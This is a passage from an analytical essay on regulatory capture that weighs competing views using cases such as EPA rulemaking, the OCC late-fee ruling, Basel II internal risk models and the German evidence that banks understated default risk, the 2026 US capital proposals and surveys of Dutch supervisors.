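Hakenes and Schnabel use a footnote to illustrate a kind of pressure that their model leaves out. The Icelandic economist Gylfi Zoega described two lawyers from the regulator arriving at a bank to find 19 SUVs outside and 19 well-prepared lawyers inside. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes the effects of a similar contest that goes on in writing for years.

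Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, wrote mainly about the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic substances. American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule. In the 1970s, reformers who wanted to end secret deals persuaded Congress to open the process further, but the law never limited how much people could send in. Appeal courts limit the length and even the font size of briefs, and trial judges can exclude evidence that wastes time, but agencies can't limit what they receive in these ways. Wagner attributes the resulting excess of information to "filter failure", a phrase she borrows from the writer Clay Shirky.

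Firms with a lot at stake send letters, memoranda and technical comments, then petition against the rule once it is published. They can succeed by wearing the other side down, without convincing anyone. Groups that represent the general public must pay someone to read each new document, and as the dispute becomes more technical, they find it harder to explain to donors why it matters. Some of them drop out, occasionally halfway through.

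The agency then loses the people who would have pointed out which parts of the industry's material were wrong or irrelevant. Most of what is in its file comes from the industry, as do most of the threats to sue. Wagner adds that staff who are short of time, including some who joined the agency out of conviction, may be relieved to let the industry write the rule.

In the ten-tests example, the firm hid nine results. But an official who receives all ten, along with ten thousand pages about how the firm ran the tests, and has a month to read them may be no better off. Wagner argues that this sort of capture thrives "even when agency officials are determined to resist this pressure". She is more cautious about the size of its effect, saying that a lopsided file probably affects at least some of the choices in a final rule.

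Wagner also thinks capture can happen when nobody is trying to manipulate the agency, because the law rewards everyone for sending too much. Carpenter and Moss's definition would exclude this, since it requires the industry to have intended the result. Intent also affects the remedy. An agency can penalise a firm that deliberately overloads it with information, but if all the firms are just being thorough, only a change in the procedure will help.

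The weak point in her argument is the word "excessive". She concedes that it is hard to determine when information becomes excessive, and that the answer is open to dispute. Some chemicals need thousands of pages, and a file that is long because the subject requires it looks the same as one made long as a strategy.

### Better data or different people

If the second view is right, a regulator should improve when it gets evidence that the firms haven't chosen and staff who can understand it. In the ten-tests example, the regulator needs to run only a few tests itself, since two passes bring the risk down to 4% and three bring it below 1%. The ECB's review of banks' models suggests that spending on supervision also works in practice. The agency Wagner describes is a partial exception, because it already has more data than it can use. She would instead have judges defer more to an agency when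 a balanced range of groups has taken part in making the rule.

Hakenes and Schnabel recommend paying regulators much more, so that regulatory agencies can compete with banks for the best people. They also suggest simpler rules, or at least a simple minimum alongside the complex ones. One such minimum is a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its assets without weighting the assets for risk, so supervisors can check it without help from the bank's modellers.

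The two views conflict most directly over the recommendation on pay. Many people who understand banks' models have worked at banks. A bank's former risk modeller is close to an ideal recruit if the problem is a lack of knowledge, since she will guess that there were ten tests and may have run them herself. But if the problem is outlook, hiring her may bring the banks' outlook into the agency.

The ten-tests example can show how an official's outlook affects her judgment, if we treat the outlook as a starting belief. An official who starts out believing that only 10% of systems are unsafe will put the risk at 2% after seeing a single pass, while a colleague who started at 50% will put it at 17%. The first official also has less reason to ask whether there were other tests. If the firm had to hand over all ten results, the two officials would agree, because ten passes would reassure both and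 one failure would prove the system unsafe. Real evidence is seldom that decisive, but the less of it a firm releases, the more the decision depends on what the official believed beforehand. Both explanations can therefore be true of the same agency.

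## The third view: reliance on industry is legitimate and capture is over-diagnosed

Both explanations assume that something has gone wrong. People who hold the third view think critics often conclude that industry has captured an agency without first showing this, just because officials work closely with firms or made a decision that the firms liked.

The law professor Dorit Reiss goes furthest in *The Benefits of Capture* (2012). She argues that scholars say "capture" when they already dislike a close relationship between an agency and an industry, and "collaboration" when much the same relationship turns out well. She wants them to study when closeness serves the public better than the realistic alternatives.

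Her main example is American aviation. Since 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let airlines and their staff report safety problems in return for a waiver of penalties, except in narrow cases such as crimes. In 2001 it also promised not to use the reports for punishment or release them to outsiders. The policy brought in about 900,000 reports, and government auditors said that the FAA could not get such information any other way, though a cynic would call the policy a gift to the airlines. The researcher Russell Mills found a connection between the reports and the FAA's later safety orders. The policy gave airlines less reason to hide their failures than the firm in the ten-tests example, which would lose an approval by disclosing them.

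Reiss's counter-example also comes from the FAA. In 2007 it emerged that many Southwest Airlines planes did not comply with an FAA safety order, and some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently warned of the cracks as early as 2003, but the agency's principal maintenance inspector was close to Southwest's managers. FAA staff let the planes fly and even told the airline when to expect inspections, whereas under the reporting scheme information went from the airlines to the agency. Reiss calls her article a thought piece, presents no new data, and does not claim that the reports caused the long fall in fatal accidents.

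### Agreement and bad outcomes

Officials may agree with firms because the firms are right, or because both have learned the same economics. Carpenter and Moss do not count a shift in the intellectual climate as capture unless firms deliberately caused it for their own benefit and it harmed the public.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor, points out in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that influence is the difference between what a regulator did and what it would have done without the lobbying, which nobody can observe. Even proof that lobbying worked would not establish capture. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to weaken a planned rule, so that the rule costs firms billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The firms are still worse off than with no rule, and the public may also have gained from the lobbying if the original plan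 would have cost far more than it was worth.

Some famous cases of capture look less like capture once someone checks the records. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission decided not to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later scholars said it was protecting established stations from competitors. According to Wallach's review, David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the evidence and found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose frequencies to commercial stations. The broadcasters themselves were split, and some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion.

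Kwak, despite his own theory, accepts that bad outcomes don't prove bad policy. A rule might be worth $1 billion a year to the economy but carry a 1% chance each year of a $50 billion loss. The expected loss is $0.5 billion a year, so the rule is worth having, though it will look like a mistake in the year the loss arrives. A critic would have to show that officials should have known the chance was nearer 5%, which makes the expected loss $2.5 billion a year. Kwak is highly sceptical that the financial crisis was bad luck of this kind.

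Southwest had another accident in April 2011, when the skin of a plane's fuselage tore open in flight. Investigators reported that nobody had checked that part of the plane for cracks because the airline, the manufacturer and the FAA had all believed it could not fail. This suggests that the accident resulted from a shared mistake rather than from the FAA's friendliness with the airline, which had been blamed before.

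Scholars disagree more sharply about the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which killed eleven workers. Some staff of the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had taken gifts from oil companies. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, treats the agency's failure as a clear case of capture. According to Wallach, Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, shows that the public broadly supported producing more energy, so the agency was carrying out its mandate when it rushed to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico to drilling. Shapiro also says that Congress had told the agency both to promote drilling and to make it safe. Carrigan's argument is convincing about the 5.8 million acres, but public support for drilling is a weaker excuse for poor safety checks.

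### Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss think scholars have too often concluded from suggestive evidence that agencies were captured. A favourite example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would come round to "the business and railroad view of things", and people have quoted this prediction ever since as proof that it did. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, makes a similar complaint about statistical studies, few of which can distinguish capture from cases in which the industry and the public happened to want the same thing.

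Carpenter and Moss hold that a diagnosis of capture requires a refutable account of the public interest, a shift away from it, and proof that the industry intended the shift and helped to cause it. Kwak adds that the public interest must have been knowable at the time. Carpenter and Moss argue that a motive is not enough, and compare it to a murder in which the victim had quarrelled with his son a few days before. The police should investigate the son, but a court should not convict him because of the quarrel. They admit that their standard may miss some real capture, but accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

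They expect "weak" capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them, to be fairly widespread. But the closest thing to full proof of capture they can find in America is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' entry into the market until Congress abolished it. Even there, they say, proof of the airlines' own role remains elusive.

### The late-fee ruling

Kwak's opening example, the OCC's rule that credit card late fees count as interest, is a good test of the standard. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N. A.* (1996), one of Barbara Smiley's cards carried a $15 fee for each month in which her minimum payment was more than 25 days late. South Dakota allowed the fee. An 1864 law let a national bank charge the interest allowed in its home state, and since 1978 the Court had applied the law to customers in other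 states. The case therefore depended on whether a late fee was "interest".

People disagreed about whether the fees served the public interest. Defenders say the fees make late payers cover the cost of late payment, and that without them banks would charge everyone a higher rate. Critics say card companies profit by keeping people in debt and collecting fees from them. Economists could test the defenders' claim by checking whether customers who pay on time got cheaper credit once banks could set fees freely. But the OCC had to decide before that evidence was available, when its position was, as Kwak concedes, plausible.

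The OCC's earlier policy is also unclear. In 1964 the head of the agency wrote that late charges were not properly interest, which makes its later position look like a clear reversal, but in 1988 one of its lawyers wrote that the law of the bank's home state decided whether banks could charge such fees. The Court doubted that either letter was binding policy and noted that they contradicted each other. A federal appeals court read "interest" to include late fees in 1992, though only in passing, and the highest courts of California and Colorado did so in 1995. New Jersey's highest court disagreed. Judges don't supervise banks, so the relationships Kwak describes are a poor explanation for how they read the law.

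The evidence is weakest on what the industry did. The American Bankers Association filed a brief with the Court, not with the OCC. The OCC had already supported banks in similar lawsuits, and that litigation seems to have prompted the rule. These facts don't show whether banks asked for the rule, or what the agency would have done if they hadn't. Kwak acknowledges in a footnote that the OCC may simply have been interpreting the statute, without considering the public interest.

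So the charge fails, but this doesn't clear the OCC, because the Court asked whether its reading was reasonable, not whether it was the best. An official who leaned towards banks could pick whichever reasonable reading they preferred every time and never lose in court. Carpenter and Moss's definition also requires regulation to favour the industry consistently or repeatedly, so a single ruling could not establish capture.

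### What insiders told the CFA Institute

If capture were common, one would expect people who deal with regulators every day to have seen it. *Corrupt or Collaborative?* (2016), a study by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, draws on interviews that consultants conducted in 2015 with 73 senior people in the United States, Canada, Britain and Asia. Thirty-one worked for banks and brokers, 20 for firms that invest clients' money, and 22 were regulators. The consultants did not give the interviewees' names to the CFA Institute.

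Most interviewees did not think capture was a persistent or harmful feature of financial regulation. Only one believed that the industry could capture regulators, and nobody could fully describe a case in which a firm had set out to corrupt the process. The American interviewees worried more about pressure from Congress. One interviewee called the American system "completely corrupt", but was referring to banks' donations to politicians.

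The study's obvious weakness is that everyone interviewed had either regulated the industry or worked in it, and many had done both. Regulators had reputations to protect, and firms did not want to invite stricter rules. The CFA Institute wrote that either the public had badly misjudged the industry or the interviewees had not been fully candid, and guessed that the truth lay in between. A more serious problem with using the study against Kwak is that the study described capture as corruption, so an official who had sincerely adopted the industry's outlook could truthfully say that she had seen none.

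Some of the answers support him. The consultants asked whether seniority, relationships or friendships were most useful for influencing regulators, and people in every region overwhelmingly chose relationships. Most of the regulators didn't answer. The options did not include good arguments, though, and interviewees said elsewhere that these mattered too.

The interviews support the third view more on expertise. Almost every interviewee said that regulators needed a better practical understanding of the businesses they oversee, and several suggested sending industry staff to work at the agencies for a year. Firms would say this in any case, but the FSA said much the same about its own supervisors. It is hard to tell whether a bad rule had too little industry input or too much. Several interviewees thought the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit, was unworkable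 because the industry had so little say in it, while another thought it was unworkable because the industry had twisted it. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (Yackee, 2022) uses data on 41 rules and guidance documents from America's drug regulator to argue that the losers in a dispute over regulation apply the label of capture differently from the winners.

### The reply

People who hold the first two views can answer that we learn little about how common capture is from a standard that almost no case can meet. The standard would also miss information dependence almost entirely, because a bank that supplies mistaken figures in good faith has no intent to influence the regulator.

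They can also point to a series of decisions that is harder to explain as a whole, although each one has a plausible defence. In the years around the late-fee ruling, the Fed let banks expand into the securities business, four agencies relaxed the capital rules for investments built out of bundled loans, and the SEC let big investment banks use internal models to calculate their capital.

Suppose there were ten such decisions, and an unbiased official was equally likely to go either way on each. The chance that all ten would favour the banks is 1 in 1,024, so luck is a bad explanation. But if all ten depended on one belief, such as that markets price risk well, the chance is 1 in 2. The pattern is good evidence that the decisions had a common cause, but it doesn't show whether that cause was capture or an honest mistake repeated ten times.

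If an agency consistently adopts the policies that firms favour, Shapiro would presume capture and put the burden on the agency to defend its choices. He reasons that most regulatory laws require agencies to protect the public as far as is reasonable, while firms usually want less protection than that. This reasoning suits pollution or workplace safety better than the late-fee case, since the 1864 law gave banks a permission and did not require the OCC to protect cardholders. The presumption seems a sensible reason to investigate, but treating it as a verdict would condemn agencies that agreed with firms because the firms were right.

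Some of Kwak's other cases are harder to defend because the agency neglected an existing rule. The Office of Thrift Supervision let the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital, which made it look sounder and spared it extra restrictions. It is difficult to argue that backdating is good for borrowers, whereas the benefit of late fees is debatable.

### Telling agreement from capture

Officials' behaviour can show whether they honestly agree with industry or have been cognitively captured, even without proof of what any firm intended. The most useful sign of capture is that their views change with firms' interests when the evidence has not changed. An official who sincerely prefers one national rule for banks to fifty state rules should still prefer it when the national rule is the stricter one. An official who trusts markets should be as reluctant to rescue a failing bank as to regulate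 a healthy one. If officials abandon a principle each time the industry's interest changes, it probably isn't what drives their decisions. The Fed's help for Bear Stearns, which Buiter criticised, is not a clear sign of capture, because by then the Fed had new evidence that the whole system was in danger.

Another useful test is whether people without ties to the industry reach the same view from the same material, as several courts did on late fees. These people also need a different background. Before the crisis, many economists with no links to banks shared the banks' optimism, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Comparisons among officials can help too. Some are available for the Basel Committee, from leaked votes by its members and Young's study of bank lobbying there.

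Honest mistakes should go in both directions, so there is little reason to suspect officials if the risk estimates they approve turn out too high about as often as too low. If the estimates are too low at bank after bank, something is biased, but it could be the data as easily as the officials. To find out which, one can give the officials figures that the firms did not supply. Officials who merely lacked information should then change their decisions, while those who have adopted the industry's outlook will tend to explain the new figures away. According to the evaluators, IMF staff did something close to this before the crisis.

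## Do rules built on banks' own models favour the banks?

Banks' own risk models make it possible to check whether mistakes run in one direction. If a bank puts a borrower's chance of default at 1%, one loan can't show whether the estimate is right, but with tens of thousands of loans, anyone who has the data can compare the forecasts with the defaults. Three economists did this for Germany and found that banks had forecast too few defaults in every year studied, even though supervisors had examined and approved their models. It is harder to say why the supervisors let this happen.

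### Why regulators let banks use their own models

Basel I, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital, had only five risk weights and gave every unsecured company loan the same weight, whether the borrower was a profitable manufacturer or a failing retailer. Weaker companies pay more interest, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by lending to them. A bank could also sell its safest loans, for which 8% capital was more than the risk justified, and keep the rest. Officials knew that the rule therefore encouraged the risk-taking it was meant to contain.

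The rules first allowed banks to use their own models for trading. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed fixed charges for *market risk*, the risk that securities and currencies change in price. Banks objected, correctly but also in their own interest, that they already measured this risk more accurately and that fixed charges took too little account of holdings whose gains and losses offset each other. A 1996 amendment let a bank use its own model to calculate the ten-day loss it expected to exceed only 1% of the time, and required it to hold at least three times that amount as capital.

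Supervisors kept a check that did not require them to trust the bank. They counted the days in a year on which the bank lost more than its model's daily forecast. A sound model should produce two or three such days out of about 250. With five or more, the multiplier could rise above three, and with ten or more it rose to four. A bank that badly understated its trading risks would face a higher capital requirement within a year or so.

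Models of loan risk can't be checked as quickly, because a sound company may have only a 0.5% chance of defaulting in a given year. Even so, Basel II extended the use of models to loans in 2004, after negotiations in which banks lobbied hard. There were good reasons for this. Large banks already rated their borrowers to price loans, and basing capital requirements on those ratings would stop penalising banks for lending to safe companies. Officials also wanted banks to invest in measuring risk, so they deliberately set the new formula to require slightly less capital on average than the fixed weights did. This concession was separate from anything banks gained through what they reported.

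### How a bank's estimate becomes capital

The committee wrote the formula and let banks supply the inputs. In the simpler *foundation* version of Basel II's internal ratings approach, a bank estimates only the probability that the borrower will default within a year. In the *advanced* version it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default, what share of that the bank would lose, and how long the loan has left to run.

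The formula takes the default probability for an ordinary year and converts it into a default rate for a year so bad that it should come once in a thousand. It multiplies this rate by the share of the loan that the bank would lose. It then subtracts the loss to expect in an ordinary year, which the bank should cover from interest and from money it has already set aside. A final factor adjusts for the length of the loan, because a long loan can lose value well before the borrower defaults. In symbols:

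K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b)

K is the capital required as a share of the loan, PD the probability of default, LGD the share lost after a default and M the remaining years. N gives the probability of falling below a point on the standard bell curve, and G does the reverse. R measures how closely borrowers' finances follow the economy, and is very nearly 0.24 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD)). The maturity term b equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)². Multiplying K by 12.5 gives the risk weight, since 12.5 × 8% is 100%.

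Suppose a bank makes a £100 million company loan with the committee's standard values of a 45% loss on default and a 2.5-year maturity. If the bank reports a default probability of 1%, the default rate in the terrible year is 14.0%. The bank would lose 45% of that, or 6.3% of the loan. Subtracting the ordinary loss of 0.45% leaves about 5.9%, and the maturity factor of 1.26 raises this to 7.4%. The bank therefore needs £7.4 million of capital, and the risk weight is 92%. If it reports a default probability of 0.5% for the same loan, it needs £5.6 million.

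| Reported default probability | Default rate in the terrible year | Risk weight | Capital on £100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.0% | 92.3% | £7.4 million |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 69.6% | £5.6 million |
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 29.7% | £2.4 million |
| 0.05% | 2.0% | 19.7% | £1.6 million |

These weights agree with the illustrative ones in the Basel II text. Halving the estimated probability of default from 1% to 0.5% cuts the required capital by a quarter, and halving it from 0.1% to 0.05% cuts it by a third, though nothing about the borrower has changed. The same proportional cut in the estimate therefore reduces required capital by a larger share on loans that look safer.

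They are also the hardest to check. Suppose a bank has 200 such borrowers and reports a 0.5% yearly chance of default for each, when the truth is 1%. On average, about two will default each year instead of one. But a bank whose 0.5% estimate was right would also have two or more defaults in about 26% of years, so one such year is weak evidence that the estimate is too low. Several years of records would help, but defaults bunch together in recessions, so the bank can blame a bad run on the economy.

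### What German banks reported

The way Germany introduced Basel II in 2007 created a good natural experiment. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used data from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, whose credit register lists every bank's lending of €1.5 million or more to a company. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks applied to use their own models, but they accounted for about half of the loans.

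A bank had to move its loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, under an agreed plan of up to five years. Before each move, it had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and supervisors had to examine and approve the model. Approvals were slow because supervisors had hundreds of models to examine, generally on a first-come, first-served basis. In any given year, the same bank therefore had some loans on which its estimates determined its capital and others on which they did not affect it, and it reported estimates for both.

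If a toolmaker borrows from two of these banks, its loan may be in an approved portfolio at one and in a portfolio awaiting approval at the other. Both banks have to estimate the chance that the toolmaker will default within a year, regardless of collateral, but only the first needs less capital if its estimate is low. Behn and colleagues found that estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29% lower in the approved portfolios. On the £100 million loan, lowering the estimate by a quarter, from 1% to 0.75%, would cut the capital from £7.4 million to £6.6 million.

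The comparison with actual defaults is worse for the banks. In portfolios whose models had been approved, the average estimated default rate was 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of loans defaulted each year. In portfolios still waiting for approval, the average estimate was 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. An earlier version of the study (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Bad luck in the recession can't explain the gap, because it appeared in every year from 2008 to 2012, and the German economy was recovering for much of that time.

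Poor modelling does not explain the low risk estimates either. Supervisors held back the weaker models, so the approved ones should have done better, and they were better at telling which borrowers would default. So the banks' expertise was real, as defenders of industry expertise would expect, but the overall level of risk the banks reported was too low.

The understatement was also largest where banks gained most from it. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted, about nine times the forecast. Among the quarter with the highest estimates, defaults were only 1.2 times the forecast. Sorting loans by estimate could explain some of this contrast, because the lowest group would include estimates that were too low by chance. But chance would also make the highest estimates too high, and they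 were slightly too low. For the same company in the same year, banks with less capital gave lower estimates than banks with more, and the best-capitalised group did not understate its risks.

Behn and colleagues estimated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. About €24 billion of that increase came from the loans that looked safest. The estimate is a rough calculation from averages.

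### Deceit or the winner's curse

Banks could understate risk without falsifying records. The understatement was in new lending, and banks did not lower the estimates on existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new approach, a change that supervisors would have noticed. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out bad news that is hard to put into figures, such as a loan officer's doubts about the borrower's managers.

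There is also an innocent explanation, which they call a *winner's curse*. Suppose a company's true default probability is 1%, and five banks estimate it at 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4%, which is right on average. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the customer. Only its estimate then appears in the register. Across thousands of companies, this would make the reported risks too low without any bank being dishonest, and a supervisor who checked a bank's model on its old customers would find nothing wrong with it.

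The best evidence that the banks did not underestimate risk by mistake is what they charged. Interest rates averaged 8.8% in the approved portfolios and 7.9% in those awaiting approval, and the difference held for the same company in the same year. A bank that won business by underestimating risk should have charged less. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew the loans were risky and priced them accordingly, but did not tell the supervisor. They had to work out the interest rates from company accounts, and did so for only a small part of the sample. A bank might also charge more because a customer has nowhere else to go, as Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) acknowledged in a draft. But it is difficult to see why market power would also make banks with little capital report lower risks.

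The large banks gained most. Only they could afford to build the models and get them approved. After the reform, the 45 banks that did so increased their lending by about 9% relative to the other banks. Among the 45, however, the bigger banks understated default probabilities less than the smaller ones. The extra lending may have done some good, but Behn and colleagues do not weigh that benefit against the weaker protection from losses.

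### Why the supervisors missed it

Behn and colleagues ask whether the supervisors were naive or captured, and find that their results fit either explanation. The large banks benefited from the reform, as a theory of capture would predict. But the supervisors examined models one at a time, so they had few defaults to judge each one by, and they did not see interest rates. They also had no long record from before the reform, because banks only began reporting their estimates to the register in 2008.

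This seems to fit the second view, that even a sceptical official can act only on what the firms supply, but not perfectly. The estimates and defaults that exposed the banks came from the Bundesbank's own register, and the Bundesbank helps to supervise the banks. The interest rates also came from accounts that it held. By 2011 or so the state had most of the evidence it needed without asking the banks for anything new. It mainly lacked someone to analyse it together, which a regulator can remedy more cheaply than a lack of information.

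If officials came to think like bankers, that could explain why nobody looked. An official who believes that banks have every reason to measure their own risks well will not think of pooling the data to check. But the register contains no information about what officials believed. Nor does the fact that banks gamed the rule show what officials believed, because banks would have had the same reason to do it under hostile supervisors.

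Another possibility is that the supervisors knew and didn't mind, because lower requirements would help the new approach to spread and encourage lending. Behn and colleagues doubt this. They cite speeches in 2013 and 2014 by Janet Yellen of the Fed and Jens Weidmann, president of the Bundesbank, who wanted to make banks' risk weights more comparable and give banks less freedom in setting them. The ECB's later review of models also suggests that supervisors became stricter once they examined the models closely, although the ECB was a new supervisor with a new mandate, which may also explain the change.

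Supervisors could settle much of this from their files. These should record who examined each model, and the register can show how far that model's forecasts fell short, so one could compare examiners who had worked in banks with those who had not. One could then give both groups the pooled figures and see whether they demanded corrections. The files are confidential, so a supervisor would have to run the comparison itself or give researchers access.

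### The same loans at different banks

The Basel Committee tested the models more simply, by giving a group of large banks the same imaginary portfolio and asking each to calculate the risk. In an exercise published in 2013, 32 banks assessed the same loans to governments, banks and companies. For the most extreme banks, the differences were enough to move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points, but 22 of the 32 were within one point. In a similar exercise with trading portfolios, the highest capital requirement was more than twice the lowest.

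These results show that supervisors had approved models that could not all be right, but they are weaker evidence of favouritism than the German study. Banks disagreed in both directions, and honest modellers also disagree, particularly about governments and large banks, which rarely default. The imaginary portfolios contained no real borrowers, so they could not show which bank was right. When the committee looked at banks' actual loans, it attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in their average risk weights to real differences in what they held.

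In 2017 the committee responded with an *output floor*. A bank may still use its models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard weights would give. The same agreement set a minimum default probability of 0.05% for company loans and ended the use of banks' own models for *operational risk*, the risk of losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. The full floor takes effect in 2028 under the committee's timetable and in 2030 under the European Union's.

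If a bank had only loans like the £100 million one, with a standard weight of 100%, the floor would set its minimum capital at £5.8 million per loan. A bank that reported a default probability of 0.1% would have to hold £5.8 million instead of £2.4 million. But if the true probability was 1%, the bank could report about 0.55% and hold £1.6 million less capital before the floor applied. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate, but it does not make estimates accurate. A bank already at the floor also has less reason to prefer safe borrowers, a preference the models were originally meant to encourage.

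The German figures suggest that banks could still understate risk by quite a lot with a floor in place. The average risk weight was 49.0% in the approved portfolios and 61.6% in those awaiting approval. The first is about 80% of the second, so a 72.5% floor would not have raised the lower figure. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different loans and the floor applies to the whole bank. The floor would matter more at a bank with many mortgages, for which models often produce very low weights.

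### America drops the models and lowers the requirement

American regulators want to go further than a floor. On 19 March 2026 the Fed, the OCC and a third agency proposed new capital rules that would end the use of internal models for credit and operational risk. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the largest banks would instead use weights set by the agencies, based on facts such as the size of a mortgage relative to the property's value or whether a household had kept up its repayments. Banks could still use revised models for market risk, with a standard method as a fallback. That distinction is sensible because supervisors can check trading losses against forecasts every day.

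The change would reduce dependence on the banks less than it seems to. Since the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest American banks have had to calculate their requirements both with standard weights and with their own models, and to meet the stricter result. A low estimate therefore could not take one of these banks below the standard requirement, whereas in Germany it could. The new weight on a company loan would also depend on the company's creditworthiness, which the bank would presumably assess itself, because American law keeps regulators from relying on credit ratings in their rules.

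In the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the agencies expected the overall amount of capital in the banking system to "modestly decrease" under the wider package but to stay substantially higher than before the financial crisis. Bloomberg's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026) reports that common equity tier 1, the best-quality capital, would fall by an estimated 4.8% for the biggest banks, 5.2% for midsize ones and 7.8% for smaller ones.

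The fall in the biggest banks' requirements would come from a separate proposal to recalculate the capital surcharge on the banks most important to the financial system, not from dropping the models. The agencies expected the part of the package that drops the models to raise those banks' requirements slightly. Smaller banks would benefit from lower standard weights, which officials can set without a bank's model. The weight on an ordinary company loan, for example, would go from 100% to 95%, which cuts the capital on a $100 million loan from $8 million to $7.6 million.

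The agencies first tried to apply the 2017 agreement in July 2023, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), with a plan that would also have ended the use of internal models for credit risk. But that plan would have raised the affected banks' requirements by 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and a revised version in 2024 would have raised those of the biggest banks by 9%. These estimates cover somewhat different banks and parts of the rules, so the differences between them are only approximate. Still, the same agencies moved from a large increase to a cut within three years, and their dependence on banks' models can't explain the change.

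Politics explains it better. Banking groups campaigned hard against the 2023 plan, and Bloomberg reports that the agencies have since largely embraced President Donald Trump's deregulatory drive. Michael Barr, who led supervision at the Fed when the agencies wrote the 2023 plan, voted against the new proposals and called such large reductions "unnecessary and unwise". Travis Hill, the head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said the agencies had to balance protection against shocks with economic growth. Both are experienced regulators with access to much the same evidence.

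So the second view accounts well for what happened with German models but badly for the American cut. Industry associations applauded the cut, but this is weak evidence that officials think like bankers, because an outlook absorbed over years of dealing with banks should not change so much after an election. Kwak's "plain old ideology" and ordinary lobbying fit the timing better. Those who think critics see capture everywhere could add that elected governments are entitled to accept more risk in return for more lending. Whether that trade is good depends on how much capital banks need, and showing that the banks wanted less does not settle that question.

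The agencies had not adopted a final rule by 1 December 2026, when Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, told Congress she expected the Fed to vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). The Fed has already finished some other changes, voting 6–1 in September to invite comments every year on the models and scenarios in its own stress tests (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026).

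Under the proposal, the Fed would adjust the surcharge automatically for economic growth and inflation, so that a bank's surcharge does not rise merely because the whole economy has grown. That principle is defensible, and for now it saves the banks money. If the adjustment works in both directions, it would raise surcharges when the economy shrinks, and banks would then have a strong reason to ask the Fed to suspend it. The Fed's response could help show whether the adjustment reflects principle or favour to the banks.

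## Do industry ties change what officials decide?

Supervisors' files are confidential, so researchers have used other evidence to study whether industry ties affect how officials do their jobs. Some have questioned officials about themselves or tracked their careers, and one team has used leaks from the Basel Committee.

### Supervisors who say "we" about finance

Kwak thinks officials tend to trust whichever side feels like their own. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, tried to measure that feeling. They sent an anonymous questionnaire to everyone who supervised financial firms at two Dutch authorities. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank, checks that banks, insurers and pension funds are financially sound, and the Autoriteit Financiële Markten (AFM) polices how financial firms behave. The 254 people in the analysis had, on average, been supervisors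 for six years and had worked in finance for almost five years before that.

The supervisors rated six statements about how strongly they identified with the financial sector, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements included that criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult, and that they usually said "we" rather than "they" when talking about it. The average score was 3.2, so the typical supervisor leaned towards disagreeing. On a similar scale for how strongly they identified with being a supervisor, they averaged 4.5.

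Supervisors who had spent longer in finance identified with it more, as Kwak would expect, but the link was weak. An extra 6.4 years in the sector went with a score only 0.18 points higher, and earlier years in finance explained about 4% of the differences in how strongly supervisors identified with it. People who had been supervisors for longer also identified with finance slightly more, rather than less, which counts against Dudley's defence of the New York Fed's long-serving supervisors.

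Veltrop and de Haan also asked the supervisors to rate their own work as they thought their boss would, because the survey was anonymous and nobody could match the answers to managers' records. Those who identified more with finance rated themselves slightly lower, by about 0.12 points on a seven-point scale for each point of identification.

Identifying with finance was linked to weaker performance only when supervisors were compared with others equally attached to their profession. The simple correlation between identifying with finance and self-rated performance was only −0.05, which could easily be chance. But supervisors who identified strongly with finance also tended to identify strongly with their profession, and people attached to their profession rated themselves higher. Among those with a weak professional identity, each extra point of identification with finance went with a self-rating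 about a quarter of a point lower. Among those with a strong one, the link practically disappeared.

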